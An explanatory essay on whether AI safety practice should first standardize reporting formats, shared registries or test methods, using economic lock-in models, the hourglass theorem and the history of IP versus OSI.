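# Which layer of AI safety practice to standardize first: reporting formats, shared registries or methods

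## What formats, registries and methods each fix, and who wants which first

AI safety practice is the work that developers, outside evaluators and governments do to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm, and to prevent that harm. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, protections such as output filters, and the published accounts of both. Much of it still follows each organization's own customs. Two companies that test for the same danger may write different questions, score them differently and publish whichever details they like. A standard replaces these customs with an agreed rule, but nobody has settled what to standardize first in AI. People can agree separately on how to write a result down, where to list it or how to produce it.

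A *format* is an agreed way to write down a result or an event. It specifies which fields a record has, what they mean and how to encode them. A *schema* is a format precise enough for a computer to check a record against it. A *registry* is a shared list that gives each item (a flaw, an incident, a trial, a test result) one entry and one identifier. A *method standard* is an agreed procedure for testing a system or reducing a risk.

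People often confuse method standards with *process standards*, which set out how an organization manages its work. ISO 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a process standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar one for AI. A process standard might require a company to put a named person in charge of dangerous-capability testing and to review the results every quarter. The company could meet that requirement even if the test itself were useless.

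### One test, followed through the layers

A method is how a developer designs, runs, scores and interprets a test. Suppose a developer, Company A, wants to know whether its new model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Its staff write 100 multiple-choice questions, each describing an ordinary experiment that failed and asking the model for the cause. They allow no web search, give one point per correct answer and average the scores from five runs. They decide beforehand that a score below 60, the average for a group of biology undergraduates, would be good evidence that the model lacks the skill.

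After the model scores 64, Company A has to record the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a realistic list of what to include. It is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria. Following it, Company A would report the exact model version, the protections active during the test, the techniques its staff used to draw out the model's full ability (called elicitation), the number of runs and the human score for comparison. The record might read: version 3.1, output filter off, reasoning effort at maximum, five runs, 64 points. Another field could mark the result as first-party, meaning that the developer ran the test itself; a third-party result comes from someone independent. If every developer used these fields with these meanings, they would share a format.

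Company A then sends the record to a public registry, where it becomes entry 0417. In March an outside biologist finds an error in the answer key. The corrected score goes under the same entry number, so nobody later counts it as a second test.

Now Company B reports that its own model scored 41.

If the two companies share only the format, a reader can see that B wrote different questions, left its filter on and ran the model at a lower reasoning setting. These differences might explain the gap between 41 and 64, but the reader still cannot tell which model is more capable. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, similarly says that reporting can show whether evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but cannot establish that two methods measure the same thing. *Toward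 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that two labs may also seem to measure the same risk while starting from different threats. Company A has a lone novice in mind, for example, while B may have been worried about a trained chemist. STREAM includes a field for the assumed attacker, which would reveal this difference but not remove it.

If they share only the method, both run the same 100 questions under the same scoring rule, and B looks safer. But if B left its filter on without recording it, the 41 may measure the filter. A strict enough method standard would forbid that by specifying the filter setting along with the questions, but the reader would then have to trust that B complied.

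A shared registry on its own lets readers check whether a company has reported all the tests it registered. If a company logged four tests in the spring and mentioned three in its launch report, readers can ask about the fourth, though the registry entries may not contain enough detail to interpret any of them. This check depends on companies registering tests before they see the results. If they register tests only afterward, they can leave out embarrassing results about as easily as they could without a registry.

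### Three degrees of adoption

A company may adopt a standard by citing it, by filling in its fields, or by changing what it does because of the standard, for example by rerunning the test with the filter off or delaying a release. People who count adopters usually count the companies that cite the standard, because citations are the easiest to see.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the fields in STREAM, and finds that each contained some useful details that the others left out. Those reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison gives a baseline for how much developers disclosed without a common format. It cannot show whether anyone has tested differently since. In a 2026 report on AI standards, NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between the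 outputs of standards work and its outcomes and goals.

A standard can be widely adopted without making anything safer. STREAM tries to prevent superficial compliance by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because vaguer questions would invite vague answers. But STREAM acknowledges that a report can meet its standard even when the evaluation is "highly flawed", as long as the report gives outside reviewers enough information to notice. If Company A's test questions are poor, reporting them completely helps only if someone reads the report and has the power to act.

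Method standards can also be widely used without reducing harm. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Carmakers all used the same official test, but the cars still polluted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, rightly treats a risk-management standard as credible only if it reduces harm, and counting its users can't show whether it does.

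### Choosing too early, and getting stuck

The usual worry about standardizing methods first is that the choice will be wrong and will then stick. Those are separate misfortunes.

*Premature standardization* means fixing a choice before enough is known to choose well. Suppose developers all agree on Company A's 100 questions this year, before anyone has checked whether a model that answers them can help someone in a real laboratory. The questions may test only textbook knowledge.

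*Lock-in* comes later. Suppose thirty developers have published three years of scores on the test, and regulators have written the 60-point line into their rules. When a better test appears, nobody wants to switch alone, because a score on the new test can't be compared with existing scores. All thirty keep using a test that none of them would choose today. A premature choice does little damage if everyone can easily drop it, but even a choice that was sensible at the time can lock people in. Formats can do this too. A record designed for single questions and answers can't hold an AI agent's six hours of work with software tools.

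According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, standard-setters must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology moves or fall back on vague phrases like "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance. This problem is probably worst for methods, because any particular set of test questions will go out of date sooner than a reporting field such as the model's version number.

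### Who wants which first

People building shared evaluation records want to add a common layer over competing methods without changing them, because they expect describing differences to be easier than eliminating them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, call their schema and results database a "translation layer" over existing evaluation harnesses, the software that puts test questions to a model and scores the answers. They require few fields so that old and incomplete results can be included, and they keep both scores when two sources conflict. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, likewise prefer a "permissive reporting standard" to a checklist.

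Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to regulation in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. They propose that each AI system come with a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file which they compare to a nutrition label on food. It would identify the system and its version, state the intended use, describe the training data and give figures for performance, fairness and energy use. A further section would map this information onto laws such as the EU's AI Act. Legislators would decide what a system must achieve and the technical standard would set how a company demonstrates it, so two governments with different thresholds could use the same file.

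Wasi and colleagues expect the manifest to spread through purchasing, without a treaty. Their closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and government procurement rules. On their timetable, large public buyers would demand manifests within one or two years, the big cloud companies would converge on a schema in about three, and ISO might ratify it in four or five. This forecast relies on analogies, one of which is weak. They credit much of the success of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to ISO 27001, but they acknowledge that ISO 27001 governs how a company runs its security, while a manifest describes how a product behaves. By their dates, the standard was also formalized in 2005, seven years before the law was proposed. It is therefore a precedent for having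 a process standard ready when a law arrives, rather than for spreading a product manifest through purchasing.

They acknowledge that a digital signature on the manifest would guarantee that nobody has altered the numbers since the company signed them, but not that the numbers are truthful, because the company may have picked a flattering test set. They warn that without outside checks the result could be "compliance theater", so they want independent auditors to rerun evaluations on the same data. They also call for public money for the science of AI evaluation, because a manifest is only as good as the metrics in it. Here they concede a considerable amount to people who would start with methods.

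Those who want methods standardized first start from measurement. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation results as incomparable and attributes this to the lack of a general theory of measurement. On this view, better record-keeping would not make the results comparable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise finds that current risk measurement generally lacks standardization, repeatability and precision. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) use evidence from other industries to argue that early agreement on definitions and measurement prevents lock-in, though they also warn against rigid frameworks.

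Governments have begun to act on something like this view. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a network that aims to build internationally recognized ways of measuring advanced AI. Its ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network has since published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

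GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes a narrower proposal. It recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, so that outsiders can compare companies. NTI declines to pick an order. Its working group plans to develop a reporting template alongside its work on which methods are valid, and it intends to say where the evidence does not support a comparison.

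### The layers leak

All of this assumes that people can fix one layer and leave the next one open. Often they can't.

The risk manifest is a reporting format that contains a method standard for energy use. Wasi and colleagues answer the fear of lock-in partly by promising that standards will specify what a company must demonstrate but not how. Yet they also require each system's developer to report energy use under a standardized setting that fixes the task, the hardware and the measurement protocol, and the energy section of their sample record names a particular protocol. A company with a better way of measuring energy must still run the named one to fill in the field. Their fairness rule fixes only part of the method. A company must report at least one overall metric and one that compares subgroups, such as equalized odds (whether the system makes errors at the same rate for each group),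 but it may choose which metrics to use and must explain the choice.

Other fields in the same sample record don't fix what their entries mean. One gives a "prompt injection pass rate" of 0.93. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The record omits which attacks were tried and how many, so one company could enter 0.93 after twenty weak attempts and another after twenty thousand serious ones. Another field rates a privacy risk as "medium" without defining the scale. A free-text field briefly describes how the training data was filtered, in the company's own words. Software would accept all of these entries even though readers couldn't compare them with another company's.

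So the wording of a field affects how much of the method a reporting format fixes. Developers can choose their own test if the field reads "Which test did you use, and why?", but not if it reads "Your score on test X". McCaslin and colleagues often take a middle course, such as requiring developers to either report a human baseline or explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

Standardizing a method or a registry can also settle part of another layer. Each evaluation harness saves results in its own layout, so developers who agree on a harness also agree on a format, even if they didn't mean to. Whoever keeps a registry must decide when two entries refer to the same thing. Reuel and colleagues found a single model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and built software to map such variants to stable identifiers. Deciding whether two tests are the same is harder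 and requires a judgment about method.

No published study seems to have compared different orders of standardization, for instance by following one group of developers that agreed on formats first and another that began with methods. Such a study would be hard to run because few organizations build the most capable models, they read each other's reports, and the worst harms are rare enough that a difference in safety might take years to appear. Anyone choosing an order has to rely on indirect evidence: economic models of how standards spread, the histories of other industries, trials of reporting rules in medicine and the short record of AI's own rules. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the order. For example, an industry that began with a format may have done so because its methods already worked, in which case the format deserves less credit than it usually gets.

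## What economic and network theory predicts about the order

Developers who use the same test can compare scores, so each one benefits when another adopts it. Economists call this a *network effect*. Since the early 1980s they have modeled how it can spread one standard and shut out the rest, mostly with typewriters, railways and video recorders in mind. Computer scientists have added theories about layered software. None of this work is about AI safety, and the worked examples here that apply it to safety methods use invented numbers.

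### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out an early version, though most people cite a 1989 article. In the model, two technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology benefits them more at that moment. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer one technology, and the other half, the S type, prefer its rival. Both types also benefit more from a technology the more people have already adopted it, for instance because use has improved it.

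Suppose the two technologies are tests for dangerous biological knowledge, one a written quiz and the other a supervised laboratory trial. R developers want cheap results, so they value the quiz at 10 points and the trial at 5. S developers want realistic results, so they value the quiz at 5 and the trial at 10. Each earlier user of a test makes it worth 2 points more to everyone, because there is one more score to compare with. Six developers arrive in the order R, S, R, R, R, S.

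| Developer | Type | Value of quiz | Value of trial | Choice | Quiz's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | quiz | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | trial | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | quiz | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | quiz | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | quiz | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | quiz | 4 |

The sixth developer would have preferred the trial but picks the quiz anyway. Every later developer will do the same, and each one widens the gap between the two.

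In general, S developers give up on the trial once the quiz's lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s, where aS and bS are the values they put on the quiz and the trial before anyone has adopted either, and s is the gain from each earlier user. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, describes this as a point of no return. In the example, the threshold is (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is enough. The trial wins in the same way if it gets three ahead. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the quiz's lead by one. One test eventually gets three ahead, and each has an equal chance of winning. This takes nine developers on average, but in one case out of four the first three settle it.

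If a government recruits two users for the quiz before anyone else has chosen, the quiz's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Once the trial is ten users ahead, the same two recruits would make no difference. A push toward one method therefore takes the least effort at the start, when people also know least about which method is good.

The winner may well be the worse technology. Arthur's simplest case has one type of adopter. Say every developer values the quiz at 10 points and the trial at 8, but each earlier user of a method raises its value, by 1 point for the quiz and 3 for the trial, because laboratory work improves more with practice. The first developer picks the quiz, and so does everyone after. The sixth gets 15 points from it. If the first five had chosen the trial, it would now be worth 23, but with no users it is still worth 8. A subsidy would have to exceed 7 points to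 get the sixth developer to choose the trial, and it would have to be larger for each developer after that.

This result depends on tests continuing to gain as they become more popular. If a test could gain at most 4 points from its popularity, an S developer would always prefer the trial (at least 10 points, against at most 9 for the quiz), and both tests would survive. Arthur notes that technologies can share a market when their returns level off. They also share it when popularity raises costs, as with hydroelectric dams once the best sites are taken. Laboratory trials may also become more expensive as demand grows, if few laboratories can run them.

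### Why everyone may want to switch and nobody does

In Arthur's model, adopters never reconsider their choice. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether firms that can reconsider might still keep an old standard when a better one is available. They found that the firms switch if they all have the same preferences and know it.

Suppose two companies use an old test. If both move to a new one, each gains 4. A company that moves alone loses 6, because its scores can't be compared with anyone else's, and the company left behind loses 3. Either can safely go first, since the other then gains 4 if it follows and loses 3 if it doesn't.

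Now suppose each company knows only its own preference and thinks there is an even chance that the other dislikes the new test and would stay put. Going first is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average. A company that waits loses nothing and can still follow if the other moves. So both wait, although both want the new test. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". With these numbers, a company would have to be more than 60% sure that the other would follow before it made any sense to go first.

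If both companies want to switch tests, they can overcome this inertia by telling each other. But if one mildly prefers the old test, talking can backfire, because that company's objection may stop the other from making a switch that would have benefited the two companies overall. This kind of inertia should be easier to overcome among a few AI developers than among millions of typists.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds people who already own the old technology to the analysis. If the change has to be gradual, the first to switch bear most of the temporary incompatibility, which slows everyone down. But newcomers may ignore the losses of the people they leave behind, and then an industry switches too readily. A developer with three years of quiz scores would lose a useful trend line if new companies moved the whole field to the laboratory trial. So we can't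 conclude that something went wrong just because an industry kept its old standard or dropped it.

### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that such traps are possible but doubted they are common. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence, the dependence of an outcome on the events that led to it. In the first degree, history decides the outcome but nobody is worse off, as when a country drives on the left. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. In the third, people had the information to see that a better path was feasible but did not take it. Only the third conflicts with the usual economic assumption that people take the gains available to them, and Liebowitz and Margolis found few convincing cases of it.

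Much of the dispute was about keyboards. Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY layout in 1873 to stop typewriters jamming. Arthur presented it as plainly inefficient for modern typing and repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that August Dvorak had been involved in much of the research favouring his layout, and that a US government trial in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists. They also argued that VHS videotape beat Betamax because its tapes ran longer, which customers wanted. These replies seriously weakened the two most popular examples of lock-in.

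They also argued more generally that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by organizing the switch. The owner of the new technology can subsidize the first users, for instance, or promise them refunds. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that the technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can set their price.

Arthur's assumption seems closer to the truth for safety tests. Many published tests are free to use, so nobody stands to profit much from moving the industry to a better one. Neither side's model accounts for the fact that a bad test would mostly harm outsiders, while a developer may be happy with a test that is easy to pass. An industry could therefore keep a poor test for years even if all its members knew it was poor and none were afraid to move first.

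Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, a company can run two tests in the same week, which economists call multi-homing. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups multi-homing with converters as one route to compatibility. The other routes are to let adopters choose separately, negotiate in a standards body or follow a leader. If developers ran the old and new tests side by side for a year, they could estimate how scores on one relate to scores on the other, and the new test would then have a year of results that could be roughly compared with older scores. This makes permanent lock-in to a test less likely than lock-in to a keyboard or a railway gauge, unless a law or contract names the old test.

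So harmful lock-in is probably rarer than Arthur's examples suggest, but second-degree regret is still a serious worry. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited its time and then stayed in use after conditions changed, such as the programming language FORTRAN. Similarly, a test that developers reasonably chose for chatbots may still be the official one when most of the risk comes from agents. In that case, a scheduled review or an expiry date would help more than a better first choice.

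### How much the shared layer should demand

These economic models treat a standard as one choice among rivals, while theories of layered systems address how much a shared standard should require. Engineers often draw such a system as an hourglass, with many applications at the top and many ways of supporting them at the bottom. Everything passes through a single *spanning layer* in between, such as the Internet Protocol. *On The Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2019) formalizes the hourglass as a theorem.

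Let S be the specification of the shared layer, meaning the list of things it guarantees. Let Π be the set of programs that people would accept as a way of building one layer on another. Beck defines two sets:

- post(S) contains everything that some program in Π can build on top of S. These are its possible applications.
- pre(S) contains everything on which some program in Π can build S. These are its possible supports.

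A specification S1 is weaker than S2 if all of its guarantees follow logically from those of S2. The hourglass theorem is that, if S1 is weaker than S2, then

post(S1) ⊆ post(S2) and pre(S1) ⊇ pre(S2).

A weaker shared layer, S1, supports no more uses than a stronger one, S2, and there are at least as many ways to implement it. People can use S2 to build anything they could build with S1, because S2 provides all of S1's guarantees. For the same reason, any system that can deliver S2 can also deliver S1.

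Designers generally want a specification to have many uses and many implementations, but the theorem shows that they have to trade one for the other. Beck therefore begins with a set N of necessary uses. A specification S is sufficient if it supports all of them (N ⊆ post(S)), and *minimally sufficient* if no strictly weaker specification is also sufficient. On this view, the best shared layer is the weakest one that still supports the uses people need.

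The theorem gives only the direction of the trade-off. Beck has no measure of how strong a specification is or how many implementations a given change would rule out. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) adds that a change in strength can leave either set unchanged. Beck also believes that weak, simple and general specifications spread more widely, but presents this as a hypothesis with supporting cases.

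In one of those cases, a web server can state how long a page will stay current, so that browsers know when they may reuse a stored copy. Requiring these statements to be accurate would have made the shared layer stronger, but in practice many operators found it easier to ignore accuracy. The web spread anyway, but browsers sometimes show stale pages, and shared stores of copied pages have been less popular because they cannot guarantee fresh ones. Beck's 2016 draft of *On the Hourglass Model* also describes a stricter design. The Grid, a framework for sharing computers between institutions, required a certificate for every user and machine. This limited the ways to implement it, though Beck leaves open how much it hurt the Grid's spread.

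A reporting format for safety tests involves the same trade-off. The test methods that produce the records lie below it, and the uses of the records lie above. If a format requires only the model version, the score and the filter setting, almost any test can supply them. If it also requires a human score on the same questions, it excludes tests that are too expensive to give to people, but readers can compare the model with people. If it requires a score on one named quiz, only one method is left, but readers can rank the models on that quiz.

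Which of these is minimally sufficient depends on N. A regulator who wants to find missing information needs only the first format, and specifying a quiz would exclude other methods for no benefit. But a regulator who has to rank companies by risk can't do it with the first format, however many companies adopt it. The weakest record that serves that purpose specifies a method. So the theorem doesn't support choosing formats over methods in general, and people who disagree about the order may be disagreeing about what the records are for.

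### Which layer gets stuck

Beck's theorem doesn't cover change over time, but *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011) simulates how a layered system might change over many generations. The simulation starts with ten layers of ten protocols each. New protocols keep appearing at random layers, and each depends on some of the protocols in the layer below. The chance that it depends on any particular one falls from 90% at the bottom of the stack to almost zero near the top, because lower layers offer more general services.

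In the model, a protocol's value is the total value of the protocols that depend on it. Two protocols compete if they share enough of the same dependents, and the less valuable one may be removed. In the standard setting, a protocol with half the value of its strongest competitor has a 37% chance of being removed each round, while one with 90% of the value is almost certain to survive the round.

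An hourglass shape appears within a few rounds. Protocols near the top rarely compete, because few of them serve the same dependents. Nearly everything above the protocols near the bottom depends on each of them, so their values are similar and few die. In the middle, each protocol gets about half of its possible dependents, and luck makes the largest difference. A few protocols there get far ahead and displace the others. The longest-lived protocol at the narrowest layer usually lasts more than half of the simulation, while 90% of the rest die within 20 rounds.

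Akhshabi and Dovrolis then gave each protocol a random quality, which raised or lowered its value. At the narrow layer, the longest-lived protocol came from the worse half in about 30% of runs. Chance alone would have made this 50%, so quality helped only moderately. Quality mattered much more at the bottom layer, where most of the survivors were good. Dovrolis told Georgia Tech that the winners in the middle are "often" lower-quality protocols that arrived early, which is a little stronger than the 30% figure supports.

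In another version, people become less likely to design new protocols for a layer where new protocols usually fail. The incumbent in the middle then becomes practically impossible to replace. Akhshabi and Dovrolis advise newcomers to avoid competing with it directly and to offer services it lacks.

Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) reports that the simulation paper was easily the most discussed in the corridors of a leading networking conference, and that detractors thought it failed to reflect reality. One referee objected that the modellers knew in advance what shape they had to produce. Another thought the Internet's narrow middle had a simpler cause, the need for one global system of addresses. Akhshabi and Dovrolis could partly answer these objections, because the hourglass still appeared in most runs when they varied all the settings at random. But their model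 assigns protocols' dependencies by chance, which is not how standards committees choose them. The simulation is best read as showing that a shared layer can become narrow and hard to change without anyone intending it.

If that carries over to safety practice, a successful reporting format will be hard to replace, so its fields deserve a lot of care. The test methods beneath it would stay open to competition, where quality counts for more. Putting a single test method in the middle would make the outcome depend more on timing. But the simulation assumes that a protocol's quality directly affects its value, and the quality of a safety method is much harder to see.

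### What it is worth to keep several methods going

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark worked out the value of this kind of competition in their study of the computer industry. In the 1960s IBM fixed the rules for how the parts of its System/360 computers connected. Separate teams could then redesign a part, such as a disk drive, without changing the rest. Several teams could attempt the same part, and the best version could replace the old one.

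Suppose the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected best of two attempts is about 0.56, of four about 1.03, and of ten about 1.54. The expected best keeps rising, but each further attempt adds less, so at some point another attempt is not worth the effort.

Splitting a system into parts raises the gain further. If four independent parts contribute equally to the variation in a system's quality, each has a standard deviation of one half. Choosing the best of four attempts at every part gives a gain of 4 × 0.5 × 1.03 = 2.06, twice the gain from choosing the best of four complete systems.

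All of this assumes that people can recognize the best attempt. For example, ten companies might each have their own filter for dangerous requests and publish a score for how well it works. If everyone adopts the filter with the highest score, its expected true quality is r × 1.54 standard deviations above the average, where r is the correlation between the published scores and the filters' true quality. With r at 0.3, that is 0.46. An industry with only two filters would do about as well if r were 0.8, so more accurate scores can make up for having fewer methods to compare.

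How much a common format helps depends on why r is low. If the true quality of the filters has a variance of 1, unrecorded test conditions add a variance of u to the scores, and differences in what the tests measure add v, then r = 1/√(1 + u + v). If the companies record their test conditions in a common format and readers can fully correct for them, u falls to zero.

If u = 3 and the tests all measure the same thing (v = 0), the format raises r from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the expected gain from 0.77 to 1.54. If u is still 3 but the tests measure very different things (v = 12), the format raises r only from 0.25 to 0.28 and the expected gain from 0.38 to 0.43, even when companies fill in every field.

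In that second case they need a shared test more than a shared form. A shared test could help people choose among ten competing filters, whereas a standard that named one filter would end the competition. So "methods first" may be good advice for methods of measurement but bad advice for methods of protection. However, companies may tune their filters to pass the test, which would lower r again. Choosing the test also requires more trustworthy (and usually more expensive) evidence to check it against.

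Registering tests in advance matters here too, because a company that runs ten equally noisy tests and publishes only the best result raises its score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the noise through luck alone. If the weakest filters get the most inflated reports, r can be negative, and then having more filters to choose from makes the expected choice worse.

Waiting for better evidence also delays the benefits of a common method. Suppose an industry picks one of ten methods today, when r is 0.2, and uses it for ten years. It gains 0.31 a year, or 3.1 in total. If it instead agrees on a record format, leaves methods open for three years and then chooses when r has reached 0.6, it gains 0.92 a year for seven years, or 6.5 in total, counting no gain during the wait. Waiting is better unless having a common method during those three years is itself worth more than about 1.1 a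 year. But if nobody learns anything from the records and r stays at 0.2, the later choice yields only 2.2. In that case, or if changing the method later is easy, the industry should choose at the start.

### What to look for in the histories

Standardizing reporting formats first should work better where several usable methods already exist, their results disagree largely because people record them differently, and someone reads the records and can act on them. There, the format should spread while people still use different methods. Within some years, weak methods should lose users to better ones, and harm should fall. If the format spreads but the methods people use don't change, there is no sign that adopting it has improved safety.

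Standardizing methods first should work better where results mean little until everyone measures the same thing, where independent evidence shows that the chosen method works, and where delay does harm. In such an industry, early records should have been of little use for comparison, however complete they were. The common method should bring a visible improvement soon after people adopt it, and it should change when better evidence arrives. If it doesn't change, that would confirm the critics' fear of lock-in.

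Dates matter in both cases. If an industry's methods had already settled before anyone wrote the format, the format's success is little evidence about whether to leave methods open. Similarly, if a method spread only after a common format had helped people choose it, its success is weak evidence for standardizing methods first.

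## Histories in which a narrow common layer won

The Internet Protocol (IP) and CVE, the public list of known software flaws, are both small shared layers that nearly everyone in their fields now uses. IP outlasted a much larger set of standards that most governments preferred. CVE began as a bare list of names, and people have since built several competing ways of judging flaws on top of it. Both are fair evidence for agreeing on a little and leaving the rest open, though neither won just because it was small.

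### What IP fixed and what it left open

In the early 1970s, a computer on one network usually couldn't exchange data with a computer on another. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a solution in 1974, and ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded its development.

IP fixes the format of addresses and packets, the small blocks of data that networks pass along. In version 4, the version that spread, an address is a 32-bit number and every packet starts with a header of at least 20 bytes. The header contains the sender's and destination's addresses, the packet's length, a counter that limits how many machines may forward the packet, and a code for the kind of data inside.

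Suppose a student whose university uses Ethernet cables sends a file to a laboratory with a satellite link. The student's computer cuts the file into packets, writes a header on each and wraps each one in an Ethernet frame. The next machine, a router, removes the frame, reads the destination, lowers the counter in the header by one and wraps the packet in whatever format the next link requires. IP doesn't guarantee that the packet will arrive. If one goes missing, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs only on the two end computers, sends it again. Waiting for lost packets would delay a telephone call too much, so designers of internet calling systems can run a different protocol over IP that doesn't resend them.

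IP doesn't specify the links below it or the applications above it. In the hourglass theorem's terms, it guarantees so little that almost any network can supply what it requires. Cerf and Kahn's original 1974 design was thicker, handling both addressing and reliable delivery in one protocol. Engineers separated the two later in the decade. IP needs a registry as well as a format, because two computers can't both use the same public address.

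### The rival that tried to settle everything

The historian Andrew Russell tells the other side's story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) began in 1977 as an ISO committee. Its founders wanted computers from any manufacturer to work together, which would also reduce the power of IBM and the telephone monopolies. They divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top, and had committees write standards for each. Every standard had to go through four drafting stages.

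Telephone engineers and computer researchers on the OSI committees disagreed about fundamentals. The engineers wanted virtual circuits, which set up a path before any data flows, as in a phone call, while the researchers wanted packets that travel independently, as they do under IP. OSI included options for both, which made it larger and more complicated. The committee held its first full meeting in 1978 and published its seven-layer model in 1984, and most of the standards that people would have to implement came after that.

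Governments backed OSI anyway. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet protocols as a non-standard American technology. The American government also planned to leave them. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move to OSI, and the Commerce Department then wrote OSI into federal purchasing rules under the name GOSIP. NIST's published rule was that agencies "shall" use GOSIP when they bought networking products with functions equivalent to GOSIP's. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the rule was adopted in February 1989 and enforced from August 1990.

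Less than five years later, in May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement and let agencies buy products based on other open standards, including the Internet's. NIST explained elsewhere that no single solution could meet the agencies' networking needs.

TCP/IP had mandates too, so GOSIP's failure doesn't show that mandates don't work. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected. *The Battle Between Standards* (Maathuis and Smit, 2003) recounts that in 1985 the US National Science Foundation required TCP/IP at any university that took its money for an Internet connection. Both agencies required software that already ran, on networks they paid for, whereas GOSIP told buyers to ask for products that were often incomplete or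 late.

### Free code, public money or a head start

There are several explanations for why these layers won, and engineers most often mention free code. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the board that oversees the Internet's architecture, compared successful and unsuccessful network protocols. It concluded that a protocol first has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters even when others haven't joined. When rivals are about equal on those points, freely available code and specifications often determine which one succeeds. Good technical design has little effect at the start. Five of the paper's cases show how these factors combine.

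| Protocol | Early adopters benefit without waiting for others? | Free code? | Initial design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP version 4 | No | Yes | Fair | Spread worldwide |
| IPX, a rival from the company Novell | No | No | Arguably better than IP | Lost to IP |
| Multicast between networks, for sending one stream to many receivers | Hardly | Yes | Debatable | Did not spread |
| WAP, for early mobile phones | Hardly | No | Poor | Did not succeed |
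| WEP, for encrypting Wi-Fi | Yes | Essentially no | Poor | Spread widely |

IP and IPX fit the free-code explanation well, but the other cases complicate it. Multicast had free code and an open specification, yet it didn't spread widely because every router between sender and receiver had to support it, and the companies that ran the routers gained little. WEP, a protection method whose main cipher wasn't open, spread because each wireless network could switch it on alone and had no alternative. Its encryption was badly flawed, so the number of users was a poor measure of wireless security. The Wi-Fi standard around it left enough room for engineers to replace it.

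Free code and public money are hard to separate as explanations for IP's success, because ARPA paid for the free code. It funded a version of TCP/IP for Berkeley Unix, an operating system that universities already used. Companies that wanted to build OSI products had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time. An IBM engineer in France told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and customers only had to load it.

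*The Business of Internetworking* (2022) argues that histories of the Internet give governments and universities too much credit. It points to companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which evaluated the competing standards, taught customers why they might want to connect their networks, and built the equipment. This is a useful correction, but it mainly explains how IP grew once organizations wanted to connect their existing networks. The companies could sell TCP/IP equipment quickly because a working protocol already existed.

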